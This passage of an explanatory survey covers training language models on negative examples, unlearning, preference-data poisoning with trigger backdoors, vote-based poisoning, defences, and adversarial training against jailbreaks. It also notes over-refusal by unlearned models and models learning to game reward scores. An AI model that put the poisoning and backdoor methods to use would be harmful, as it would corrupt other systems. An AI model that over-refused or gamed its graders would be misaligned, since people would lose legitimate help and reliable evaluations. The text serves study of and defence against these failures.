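Welleck and colleagues were trying to stop models from repeating themselves. When a conventionally trained model always picked its most probable next word, 43% of the short phrases it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The unwanted tokens are easy to find here because they are words that have already appeared. In a second version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises the phrases it repeats. Later researchers applied the same formula to toxic replies.

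Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave the model a second output. The first predicts the next token as usual, and the second estimates, for every possible token, whether it would make the text acceptable. People's labels on good and bad text train the second output. When the model writes, it combines the two:

p(token) ∝ p_language(token) × p_acceptable(token)^γ

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one, and γ sets how much the second output counts. Suppose γ is 1. An insulting word has a language probability of 30% and an acceptability of 5%, and a neutral word has 10% and 90%. The products are 0.015 and 0.09, so the neutral word becomes six times as likely as the insult.

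Because both outputs share most of the network, the model took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary model and 2 to 4 seconds for methods that run a separate classifier at every token. Anyone who has the weights can restore ordinary generation by setting γ to zero, so the method offers little protection against them.

The CRINGE loss, from Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, needs no second output. For each token of a bad answer, it picks another token that the model considers likely at that point, and trains the model to score the alternative higher:

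loss = ln(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

Here s⁻ is the model's raw score for the bad token and s⁺ is its score for the alternative. The loss is close to zero once s⁺ is much larger than s⁻. Unlikelihood training makes the bad token less likely without specifying a replacement, whereas CRINGE raises the score of a token that already scores highly. This assumes that the model is good enough for its other high-scoring tokens to be acceptable.

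After a first round of training, Adolphs and colleagues had the model write new replies, used a classifier to mark each as safe or unsafe, and trained the model on these as well. They compared the methods on a chatbot with 400 million parameters, using toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts. F1 measures how closely the chatbot's words match a person's replies in ordinary conversation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

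| Method | Replies classified as safe | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, with the model's own replies | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The last figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the classifier that marked the replies in training also scored the final test. CRINGE also did better than the alternatives when a different classifier scored the replies, but automatic scores can be too generous in general. Arora and colleagues had people judge 150 replies each from DIRECTOR and an ordinary model to the same kind of prompt. The judges rated 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71%) and 54 of the ordinary model's (36%) as safe, while the classifier had rated 90% and 61% as safe.

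F1 didn't fall, so none of the methods seems to have damaged ordinary conversation. But F1 doesn't measure whether the replies to toxic prompts were useful. In one example, the CRINGE model responded to an obscene comment by saying it was sorry the user felt that way and asking about pets. This reply is safe, but a chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user swore would be irritating.

### Preference pairs and the rejected answer

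CRINGE relies on a guess at a good alternative to each bad token, but a preference pair already includes a better answer to the same prompt. Developers usually trained a separate reward model on such pairs to predict which answer people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model. Its method, DPO, has become a standard form of preference training.

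Reinforcement learning from preferences normally includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the best possible model under this penalty gives away the reward it was optimised for. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer is

r(x, y) = β ln[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

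where p_ref is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become more likely than it was in the reference model has a positive reward, and one that has become less likely has a negative reward. A common model of human choice says that people prefer the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Putting these together gives the loss for one pair:

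loss = −ln σ(β × [change in ln p(preferred) − change in ln p(rejected)])

Both changes are measured from the reference model. At the start neither answer has changed, so the loss is −ln σ(0), or 0.69. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, with a weight of

σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred))

This weight is near one if the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and near zero if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, training could make the model's text degenerate. DPO did at least as well as the more complicated method in tests on summarising, answering single questions and controlling sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

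The rejected answer therefore serves as a negative example, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose β is 0.1. During training, the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2, and that of the rejected answer falls by 6. The gap has grown by 4, so

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × (−2 + 6)) = −ln σ(0.4) ≈ 0.51

The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51, so by this measure the model has improved. Yet the preferred answer is now only e^(−2) times as likely as before, or about a seventh. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had risen by 1 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 3.

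Both answers have lost probability, so other answers must have gained it. If the preferred answer started at 50%, the rejected one at 40% and all others at 10%, these changes would leave them at about 6.8%, 0.1% and 93.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the other answers are, and the training data contains no information about them.

### When training on refusals produces fewer refusals

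In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. In one test, the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but most of that probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

In worse cases, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Averaged over ten such prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

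This happens because the two answers are so similar. A language model represents its current state as a list of numbers, and each token also has one. The better the two lists match, the higher the token's score. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, including most of what makes them negative.

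A toy example with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let "No" be (−3, 1), "Never" (−4, −1) and "Yes" (3, 1), where the first number stands for agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Moving the state by this amount changes each word's score by

- No: −3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = −1
- Never: −4 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −6
- Yes: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

"No" has gained 5 points on "Never", as the training intended, but "Yes" has gained 6 points on "No".

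For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores differing between groups. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, as predicted. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict this drop.

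They then tested safety training on two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. The researchers ranked refusals above harmful answers and used a reward model to rank two answers of the same kind. They trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, solely to make it refuse.

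On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, the two answers in the training pair were both refusals. The models were therefore learning to prefer one refusal over another, much as the smaller model had learned to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusals to answers that complied.

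Three changes prevented the fall:

- The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This raised refusal rates more than adding ordinary training did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.
- They added ordinary training on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, so that letting its probability fall became costly.
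- They used answers from a varied set of other models, which people had labelled. These pairs caused no displacement.

These results don't show that DPO usually makes models less safe. The models already refused most of the prompts, which is why so many pairs contained two refusals, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models on general tasks. But the loss improved while the model became more willing to help with harmful requests, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem. Measuring refusals directly, on prompts outside the training set, would have revealed it. The researchers also didn't try to preserve helpfulness, so the higher refusal rates after filtering may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

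### Using only the rejected answer

Sometimes a developer has a bad answer but no good one to set beside it. This is common in *unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method is *gradient ascent*, which lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text:

loss = ln p(unwanted answer | prompt)

This is the first half of He and Glass's formula, and it also has no stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained only in this way soon wrote gibberish and could no longer answer other questions, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Even when the unwanted answer is already extremely unlikely, each training step pushes about as hard as the one before. The answer has hardly any probability left to lose, so the main effect is to damage the rest of the model.

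Their alternative, NPO, is the DPO loss without the preferred answer:

loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + [p(unwanted) / p_ref(unwanted)]^β)

The loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2 p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

The weight starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it is still about 0.71 after the log-probability of the unwanted answer has fallen by 6, but only 0.013 after a fall of 50. By then training has almost stopped lowering that answer's probability. A fall that large is possible for a long answer because its log-probability is a sum over many tokens. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to only the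 logarithm of that number.

They tested both methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and those of a model that had never been trained on those authors. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other authors succeeded while keeping most of the model's general ability. After the researchers adjusted the balance between NPO and the ordinary training, the combination could make the model forget 50% or even 90% of the authors.

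Gradient ascent could briefly do well when the task was to forget only 1% of the authors. It reached its best result at the sixth training step and then got worse quickly. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the best result came, which makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop.

The methods also failed in different ways. Models trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors, and those trained with DPO to prefer such replies, began to give that answer to common-knowledge questions too, a form of over-refusal. With NPO and ordinary training, models still answered other questions correctly, but they answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent, false statements. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO doesn't require anyone to specify a replacement answer. That is convenient for the developer, but a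 confident false answer to a medical question may be worse than a refusal.

TOFU measures whether a model forgets invented biographies, not whether it stops giving harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also left tests with adversarial prompts to future work, so their results are good evidence that NPO avoids collapse but only weak evidence that it makes a model safe.

### Where the bad answers come from

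These objectives can act only on the bad answers they are given, and random answers would teach the model little. If a random word has a probability of one in 50,000, its unlikelihood loss is 0.00002, so training on it barely changes the model. Gradient ascent would be worse because it would train at full strength against text that the model would never have written. NPO would do the same at first, because it weakens only as an answer's probability falls below its starting value, however low that value was.

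People can write or label more realistic bad answers. The toxic comments used in DIRECTOR and CRINGE came from real conversations and had been judged by people. Such data is expensive, and it stays the same while the model changes, so it may cover failures the model no longer has and miss new ones. It also depends on honest labels, and Adolphs and colleagues expect some users of a public chatbot to give false feedback on purpose.

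Negative examples drawn from the model itself are answers it might actually give. In the CRINGE experiments, adding them raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9%. On a second task, avoiding self-contradiction, the gain was smaller, from 95.3% to 96.5%. A classifier has to label these answers, and the model may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Another danger, shown in Razin and colleagues' experiment, is that two answers from the same model are often nearly identical. A model's own answers seem most useful as negatives when it still fails fairly often and the developer pairs each failure with a clearly different answer.

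Once a model rarely fails, its own answers contain few harmful examples to train against. Suppose one answer in a million is seriously harmful. If a developer has the model write four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is about 8%. At the same rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a hundred harmful answers daily.

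The developer can then look for failures deliberately. One way is to search for prompts that cause them, as He and Glass did and as developers do when they use written attacks in adversarial training. Another is to keep the prompt fixed and search for the rare bad answers to it.

### Searching for rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad answer's probability only when the model produces that answer, so progress slows as bad answers become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that adds a second language model trained to find these answers.

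The second model should produce answers that are bad but that the first model might still give. Zhao and colleagues define the ideal mixture as

target(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × e^(−β r(x, y))

where r is the reward model's score and β now sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. Say β is 1, an ordinary answer has a probability of 50% and a reward of 3, and an insult has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of −5. The ordinary answer gets 0.5 × e^(−3) ≈ 0.025 and the insult gets 0.001 × e^5 ≈ 0.148. The first model would give the ordinary answer 500 times as often, but in the target the insult is about six times as likely. A random string with an equally low reward would still be very rare, because the first model would almost never write it.

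Each round of training works as follows:

1. The second model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The program weights each answer by its value in the target divided by the probability that the second model gave it. This corrects for the ways in which the second model doesn't yet match the target.
3. Training lowers the first model's log-probability on these answers, according to their weights.
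4. The first model writes its own answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Training moves the second model closer to the target, which has changed because the first model has changed.

In step 5, the researchers chose an objective that penalises the second model for missing any kind of bad answer, because a search that found the same insult every time would miss the other kinds.

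The researchers compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE, and with a version of REINFORCE that penalised low rewards more heavily. To test whether the second model was necessary, they also compared it with a method that used the RePULSe loss but drew the bad answers from the first model. They gave every method the same total number of answers. Because RePULSe needs two sets of answers per round, its first model received half as many updates.

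The clearest result comes from a very small experiment. The researchers trained a model to continue the words "This man is a" with just two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of it producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. With standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly identical for both methods.

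The larger experiments used two models and 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. One model had 135 million parameters and wrote up to 20 tokens, and the other had 1 billion and wrote up to 100. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. After reading examples, they set the threshold low to avoid counting answers that were merely nonsense. For the larger model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the other methods between the average score and the share of bad answers. For the smaller model, it did so where bad answers were already rare. The average score included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which helps preserve fluency, so the method did not reduce bad answers simply by making the model incoherent.

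They also ran an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts, so the evidence is weak.

The same reward model guided the training and scored the results, so both steps would have missed any harmful answers it rated highly. RePULSe also did well partly because the first model had nearly finished learning, so extra updates would have helped the other methods little. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting, so that learning took longer, methods with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. They expect RePULSe to catch up eventually with more computing power, but did not test this.

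The method may also be difficult to scale up because a well-trained model produces few bad answers for the second model to learn from, yet a one-in-a-million failure matters most in well-trained models. A capable second model would also be dangerous in itself, since its purpose is to produce harmful answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn of the consequences if somebody stole or released it.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

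Image generators have no list of possible answers whose probabilities a developer can lower. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and repeatedly predict which part of it to remove, guided by the prompt. *Concept erasure* fine-tunes such a model so that naming a concept, such as nudity, steers the picture away from it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use a frozen copy of the model to set the new target for its prediction:

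target = n₀ − η (n_c − n₀)

Here n₀ is what the copy predicts without a prompt, n_c is what it predicts when given the concept's name, and η is the strength of the push. The copy supplies the negative example, so the developer needs no harmful pictures. But an erased concept can return. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, recovered erased concepts without changing the weights, by searching for numerical inputs to use in place of words. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures could also restore them, so a user might undo the erasure by accident.

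## When the preference labels themselves are poisoned

Training on negative examples makes a model safer only if the labels are right. An attacker who swaps the labels on a preference pair can make the same objective train the model to prefer the harmful answer. The attacker doesn't need to write anything harmful, because the pair already contains that answer.

Suppose a pair consists of a refusal, labelled as preferred, and a harmful answer, labelled as rejected. Earlier training has raised the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowered that of the harmful answer by 8. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss for this pair is

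−ln σ(0.1 × (2 + 8)) = −ln σ(1) ≈ 0.31

If someone swaps the labels, the two changes trade places and the loss becomes

−ln σ(0.1 × (−8 − 2)) = −ln σ(−1) ≈ 1.31

Training can now reduce the loss only by undoing what the model has learned. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model seems to rank wrongly, so the honest pair has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, and the swapped pair has σ(1), or 0.73. The swapped pair therefore pushes towards the harmful answer 2.7 times as hard as the honest pair pushes away from it, and its push gets stronger as the model gets better at refusing.

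Correctly labelled pairs can still outweigh swapped ones. If 10% of many similar pairs have swapped labels, their effects balance when σ(z) = 0.9, where z is β times the gap between the two changes. With β = 0.1, that gap is about 22, so training still strongly favours the refusal. But an attacker who swaps only pairs containing a trigger can swap all of them. Once the model has learned to recognise the trigger, the correctly labelled pairs do almost nothing to counter the swapped ones.

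### Corrupting the reward model and corrupting the final model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator. They started with about 42,500 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. In some of these pairs, they added a secret word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained a reward model on the data and used it to train a chat model by reinforcement learning.

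The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher on test pairs.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | about 210 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 210 swapped pairs were enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall. Corrupting the final chat model took about ten times as many pairs. Rando and Tramèr gave the chat models 224 test prompts with and without the trigger and scored the replies with a clean reward model. The chat models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters both showed the backdoor only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned.

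The attacker can't choose or label the model's answers during reinforcement learning, so the backdoor works only if the chat model produces harmful answers to triggered prompts by itself and the reward model scores them highly. When little of the data is poisoned, few prompts contain the trigger, and the reward model is less confident in its wrong scores. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough if reinforcement learning made two passes through it, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, though the murder-only backdoor rarely worked on other topics.

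These results apply to a developer who reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and doesn't check the labels. If the developer used new prompts, the trigger might never appear during the chat model's reinforcement learning.

### Preference training without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, so swapped labels act directly on the final model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this on 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They swapped labels in 5% of a preference dataset and added the ordinary question "What do you think?" to the affected prompts as a trigger. They favoured pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, because a reviewer is less likely to notice those swaps.

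They measured success by how far a reward model's score for the targeted quality fell below that of a model trained on clean data. With the trigger, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty never fell by more than 12. Without the trigger, the average change was under two points for every model.

In a second attack, the researchers edited the preferred answers in 3% of another dataset to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. Averaged over four subjects, mentions in response to the trigger rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points when the trigger was the ordinary question and by 93.6 points when it was an out-of-place phrase. A model that resists one trigger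 may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

Fu and colleagues found that the number of mentions grew roughly exponentially with the poisoned share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. But exponential growth is slow at first, so their formula suggests that very small shares do little.

A backdoor can also spread to triggers that the attacker never used. When the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025, the Llama model's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27. It also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data.

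### Votes from users and labels from models

Both studies assume that the attacker can alter preference pairs. The more recent *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an ordinary chatbot user, who can only write prompts and vote on the replies. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. The model writes the poisoned text, and the user's vote marks it for reinforcement.

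The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, using KTO, a method that learns from single up or down votes. One false claim concerned an imaginary animal. After training, the model chose this claim on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. But when asked an open question about what the animal was, it still gave its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to teach. After 200 poisoned examples, it appeared in 60% of the model's solutions. The researchers suggest that encouraging something the model already knows how to do is easier than overriding its knowledge.

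With DPO, the model chose the false claim about the animal in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions. The attack seems much weaker under DPO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. They tested GPT-5 only on whether it would follow the request to choose at random. It gave the false statement 43% of the time, so a user could get a current model to produce false statements to vote for. They didn't train GPT-5 on the votes, so the size of the votes' effect on it is unknown.

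Harmful votes don't always come from an attacker. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers it gave after a jailbreak. The user may simply have been pleased with the answers, but training on this praise would still reinforce them.

Developers also use language models to label preference pairs. This removes the risk of a malicious annotator, but a fault in the labelling model can affect every pair it labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs designed to expose biases towards features such as flattery, length and vagueness. The models' preferences differed from those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases, even though nobody had attacked the models.

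The reward models in Rando and Tramèr's experiment give some idea of what a poisoned AI labeller would do. One of them, trained on data that was 0.5% poisoned, wrongly ranked 57.5% of the pairs containing the trigger, so it would pass the backdoor on to any new dataset with the trigger in it. A developer who bought the labels from another company might know nothing about the data behind them. Fu and colleagues point out that developers often can't trace how their preference data was made.

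### Several annotators for each pair

The simplest defence is to have several people label each pair. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of annotators, and the developer assigns three at random to each pair and takes the majority label. The attacker wins only with at least two of the three, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This cuts the attacker's share of labels from 5% to 0.7%, but triples the cost of labelling. The 0.7% figure holds only if annotators are independent. Majority voting offers little protection if one person runs many accounts and can steer them to the same pairs, or if the annotators secretly copy their answers from the same chatbot.

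In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers. They suggest giving these tasks to different people. A malicious writer could still put a trigger in the prompt, but an honest annotator would prefer the safe answer, and the model would learn to associate the trigger with safety.

Developers can also track each annotator's reputation, such as how often they agree with others. This works only if an attacker disagrees noticeably more than honest annotators do. An attacker who supplies 5% of the labels and swaps one in ten of them poisons 0.5% of the dataset, which was enough to corrupt a reward model. Honest annotators already disagree a good deal about which answer is less harmful, so one extra disagreement in ten may not stand out.

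### Correcting for mislabelled pairs

Another approach accepts that some labels are wrong and adjusts the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label has the same probability, ε, of being wrong, independently of the others. The corrected loss is

loss = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss for the pair as labelled and L′ is the loss with the labels swapped. Averaged over random mistakes, the errors cancel and leave the loss that correct labels would have given. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula breaks down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation errors.

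An attacker's swaps aren't random. Suppose the attacker swaps exactly 5% of the labels, all on prompts with a trigger, and the developer correctly sets ε to 0.05. The overall error rate is right, but the rate is 100% for triggered prompts and zero for the rest. For a pair that the model hasn't yet learned anything about, ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5 and the corrected version has a weight of

0.95 / 0.90 − 0.5 ≈ 0.56

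The correction strengthens every label, on the assumption that honest labels on similar prompts will outweigh the mistakes. Prompts containing the trigger have no honest labels, so the correction pushes the model about 11% harder towards the attacker's answer.

In experiments with random mistakes, the corrected loss did significantly better than ordinary DPO, but it barely helped against the targeted swaps in *PoisonBench*. Fu and colleagues report that average attack success, again measured by the fall in a reward model's score, was 28.6 points with the correction and 30.0 without it. Another objective, IPO, reduced attack success to 22.7, but models trained with IPO on poisoned data also changed more on prompts without the trigger.

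Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence for deliberate swaps. It doesn't try to identify the swapped pairs. Instead, it removes the pairs whose labels could do the most damage if they were wrong. Each pair gets the score

s = β × ‖ψ(y₁) − ψ(y₂)‖

where ψ(y₁) and ψ(y₂) are lists of numbers representing the two answers, and ‖·‖ is the length of the difference between them. Swapping the labels doesn't change this score, so an attacker can't hide a pair by swapping it. The developer removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of swaps the attacker could have made. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the remaining swaps can change a simple kind of model. If the attacker makes more than K swaps, the guarantee no longer holds.

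The test used 160,000 pairs, 30% of them swapped, and measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker had swapped exactly the highest-scoring pairs, removing pairs cut this divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that chose its swaps to steer the model towards a particular target, removing pairs did only 9% better than a simpler penalty for drifting. When fewer pairs were swapped, losing clean data could do more harm than the attack.

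The defence also removes the pairs whose answers differ most. Razin and colleagues, who measured similarity differently, found that the pairs with the least similar answers were the most useful for teaching models to refuse. Using this defence might therefore remove some of the best safety data.

### Checking the labels with a second model

A second model can relabel every pair and flag those where its label differs from the original, but it makes many mistakes of its own. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model matched the human label on about 73% of test pairs, which they describe as on par with the best results on that dataset. If it were equally accurate on the training data with 0.5% poison, it would flag about 155 of the 212 poisoned pairs and more than 11,000 unpoisoned ones, so only about one flagged pair in 75 would be poisoned.

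This check assumes that the second model was trained on different data. If the developer trained it on the same poisoned pairs, it would also favour the harmful answer when the trigger was present. With 5% poison, it would flag only about 28% of the swapped pairs, judging by its accuracy on the triggered test pairs. A model from another company isn't necessarily independent, because both companies may have used the same public preference data.

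### Whether a small dataset is safer

A preference dataset has far fewer writers than the web, and the developer can find out who they are. It is also small enough to read, unlike a pretraining corpus. At one minute per pair, one person could check all 42,500 pairs in about 18 weeks of full-time work.

But each example has more influence, and one annotator can write many of them. At five minutes a pair, an annotator would need 18 hours to write the 210 or so pairs that corrupted the reward model, and about a month to write the 2,100 needed to corrupt the chat model. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for an attacker. Their view is plausible for a large workforce but less so for a small team.

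Adding clean pairs to the dataset may not help. Hillel and colleagues mixed false financial headlines into user feedback and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 10,000 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that the number of new pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

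These results may involve different kinds of attack. The theory covers attacks that mislead the training as a whole, which honest pairs directly counteract. The headlines were about a narrow subject that the clean examples hardly touched, much as clean web pages did little to weaken a simple backdoor planted in pretraining.

A small dataset is safer only if the developer controls who contributes to it and checks what they submit. When feedback comes from the public, the developer doesn't control who contributes. Before training on public votes, a developer could ask trusted annotators to judge the answers again without seeing the user's instructions. An annotator who saw only the question about the imaginary animal would have no reason to prefer the false answer.

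## Adversarial training with written attacks

Even a preference dataset with no false labels covers only the requests its writers thought of. A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when the same request is written as a scene in a play. Adversarial training means searching for such wordings, known as jailbreaks, and training the model on them.

### The worst case over all prompts

Ordinary safety training lowers the average loss over a fixed set of prompts. Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the worst prompt an attacker could find:

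minimise over θ: average over requests s of [max over x in A(s) of loss(θ, x)]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is a harmful request, and A(s) is the set of prompts an attacker could use to make that request. The loss is high when the model's answer to a prompt x is harmful. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most effective prompt, and the outer minimum is the developer's training against that prompt.

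With images, A(s) usually contains every picture that differs from the original by less than a small, fixed amount, and a search can adjust the pixels gradually until the picture fools the model. Text is harder to search because, as with backdoor triggers, words can't change gradually. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

The set of allowed prompts also has no natural boundary. An attacker can translate a request, put it in a story or spread it over several messages without changing what it asks for. Other rewrites turn it into a harmless question, so someone has to judge whether a rewrite is still the same request.

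A search over text can find bad prompts but can't show that it has found the worst one. If the measured loss falls, the model may have improved, or the search may have missed the remaining failures, as the search in *Sleeper Agents* missed the backdoored models' real trigger.

### One round of the loop

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated the process at Meta. They started with about 1,700 hand-written attacks and two copies of a model with 65 billion parameters, one to attack and one to defend. Each round has six steps:

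1. The attacking model reads prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The defending model answers them.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. The attacking model trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
5. The defending model trains on its own answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness.
6. The next round begins with the two retrained models.

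The helpfulness score discourages flat refusals. One prompt asked what people who wanted to skip taxes would ask their accountant. The model replied that skipping taxes is illegal and listed questions about legal ways to save, and that answer went into the training data. A flat refusal to write an insulting post about somebody was just as safe but scored too low on helpfulness to be included.

A weakness of step 5 is that the defending model usually gave only one answer per prompt, so if that answer was unsafe, the model had no safe answer to learn from. In the first round, Ge and colleagues got more examples by adding safety instructions to the prompts. They then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instructions. In the last round, they drew several answers to each prompt and kept a good one.

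After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7% according to a reward model, but by 53.7% according to human judges. A reward model had also chosen the training examples, so the defending model may partly have learned to get high scores from it. Ge and colleagues report that helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

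If every training prompt is an attack, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The training data therefore also needs harmless prompts that look suspicious. A model can easily tell a recipe from a jailbreak, so adding recipes would not stop it from refusing every prompt that mentions weapons or hacking.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A harmful request might be for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public files. The attacking model makes harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look dangerous. The defending model loses points for answering harmful requests harmfully or refusing harmless ones. A classifier checks that the disguise has not made a harmless request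 harmful or a harmful one harmless, since that would train the defending model to give the wrong response.

### How long people take to find a failure

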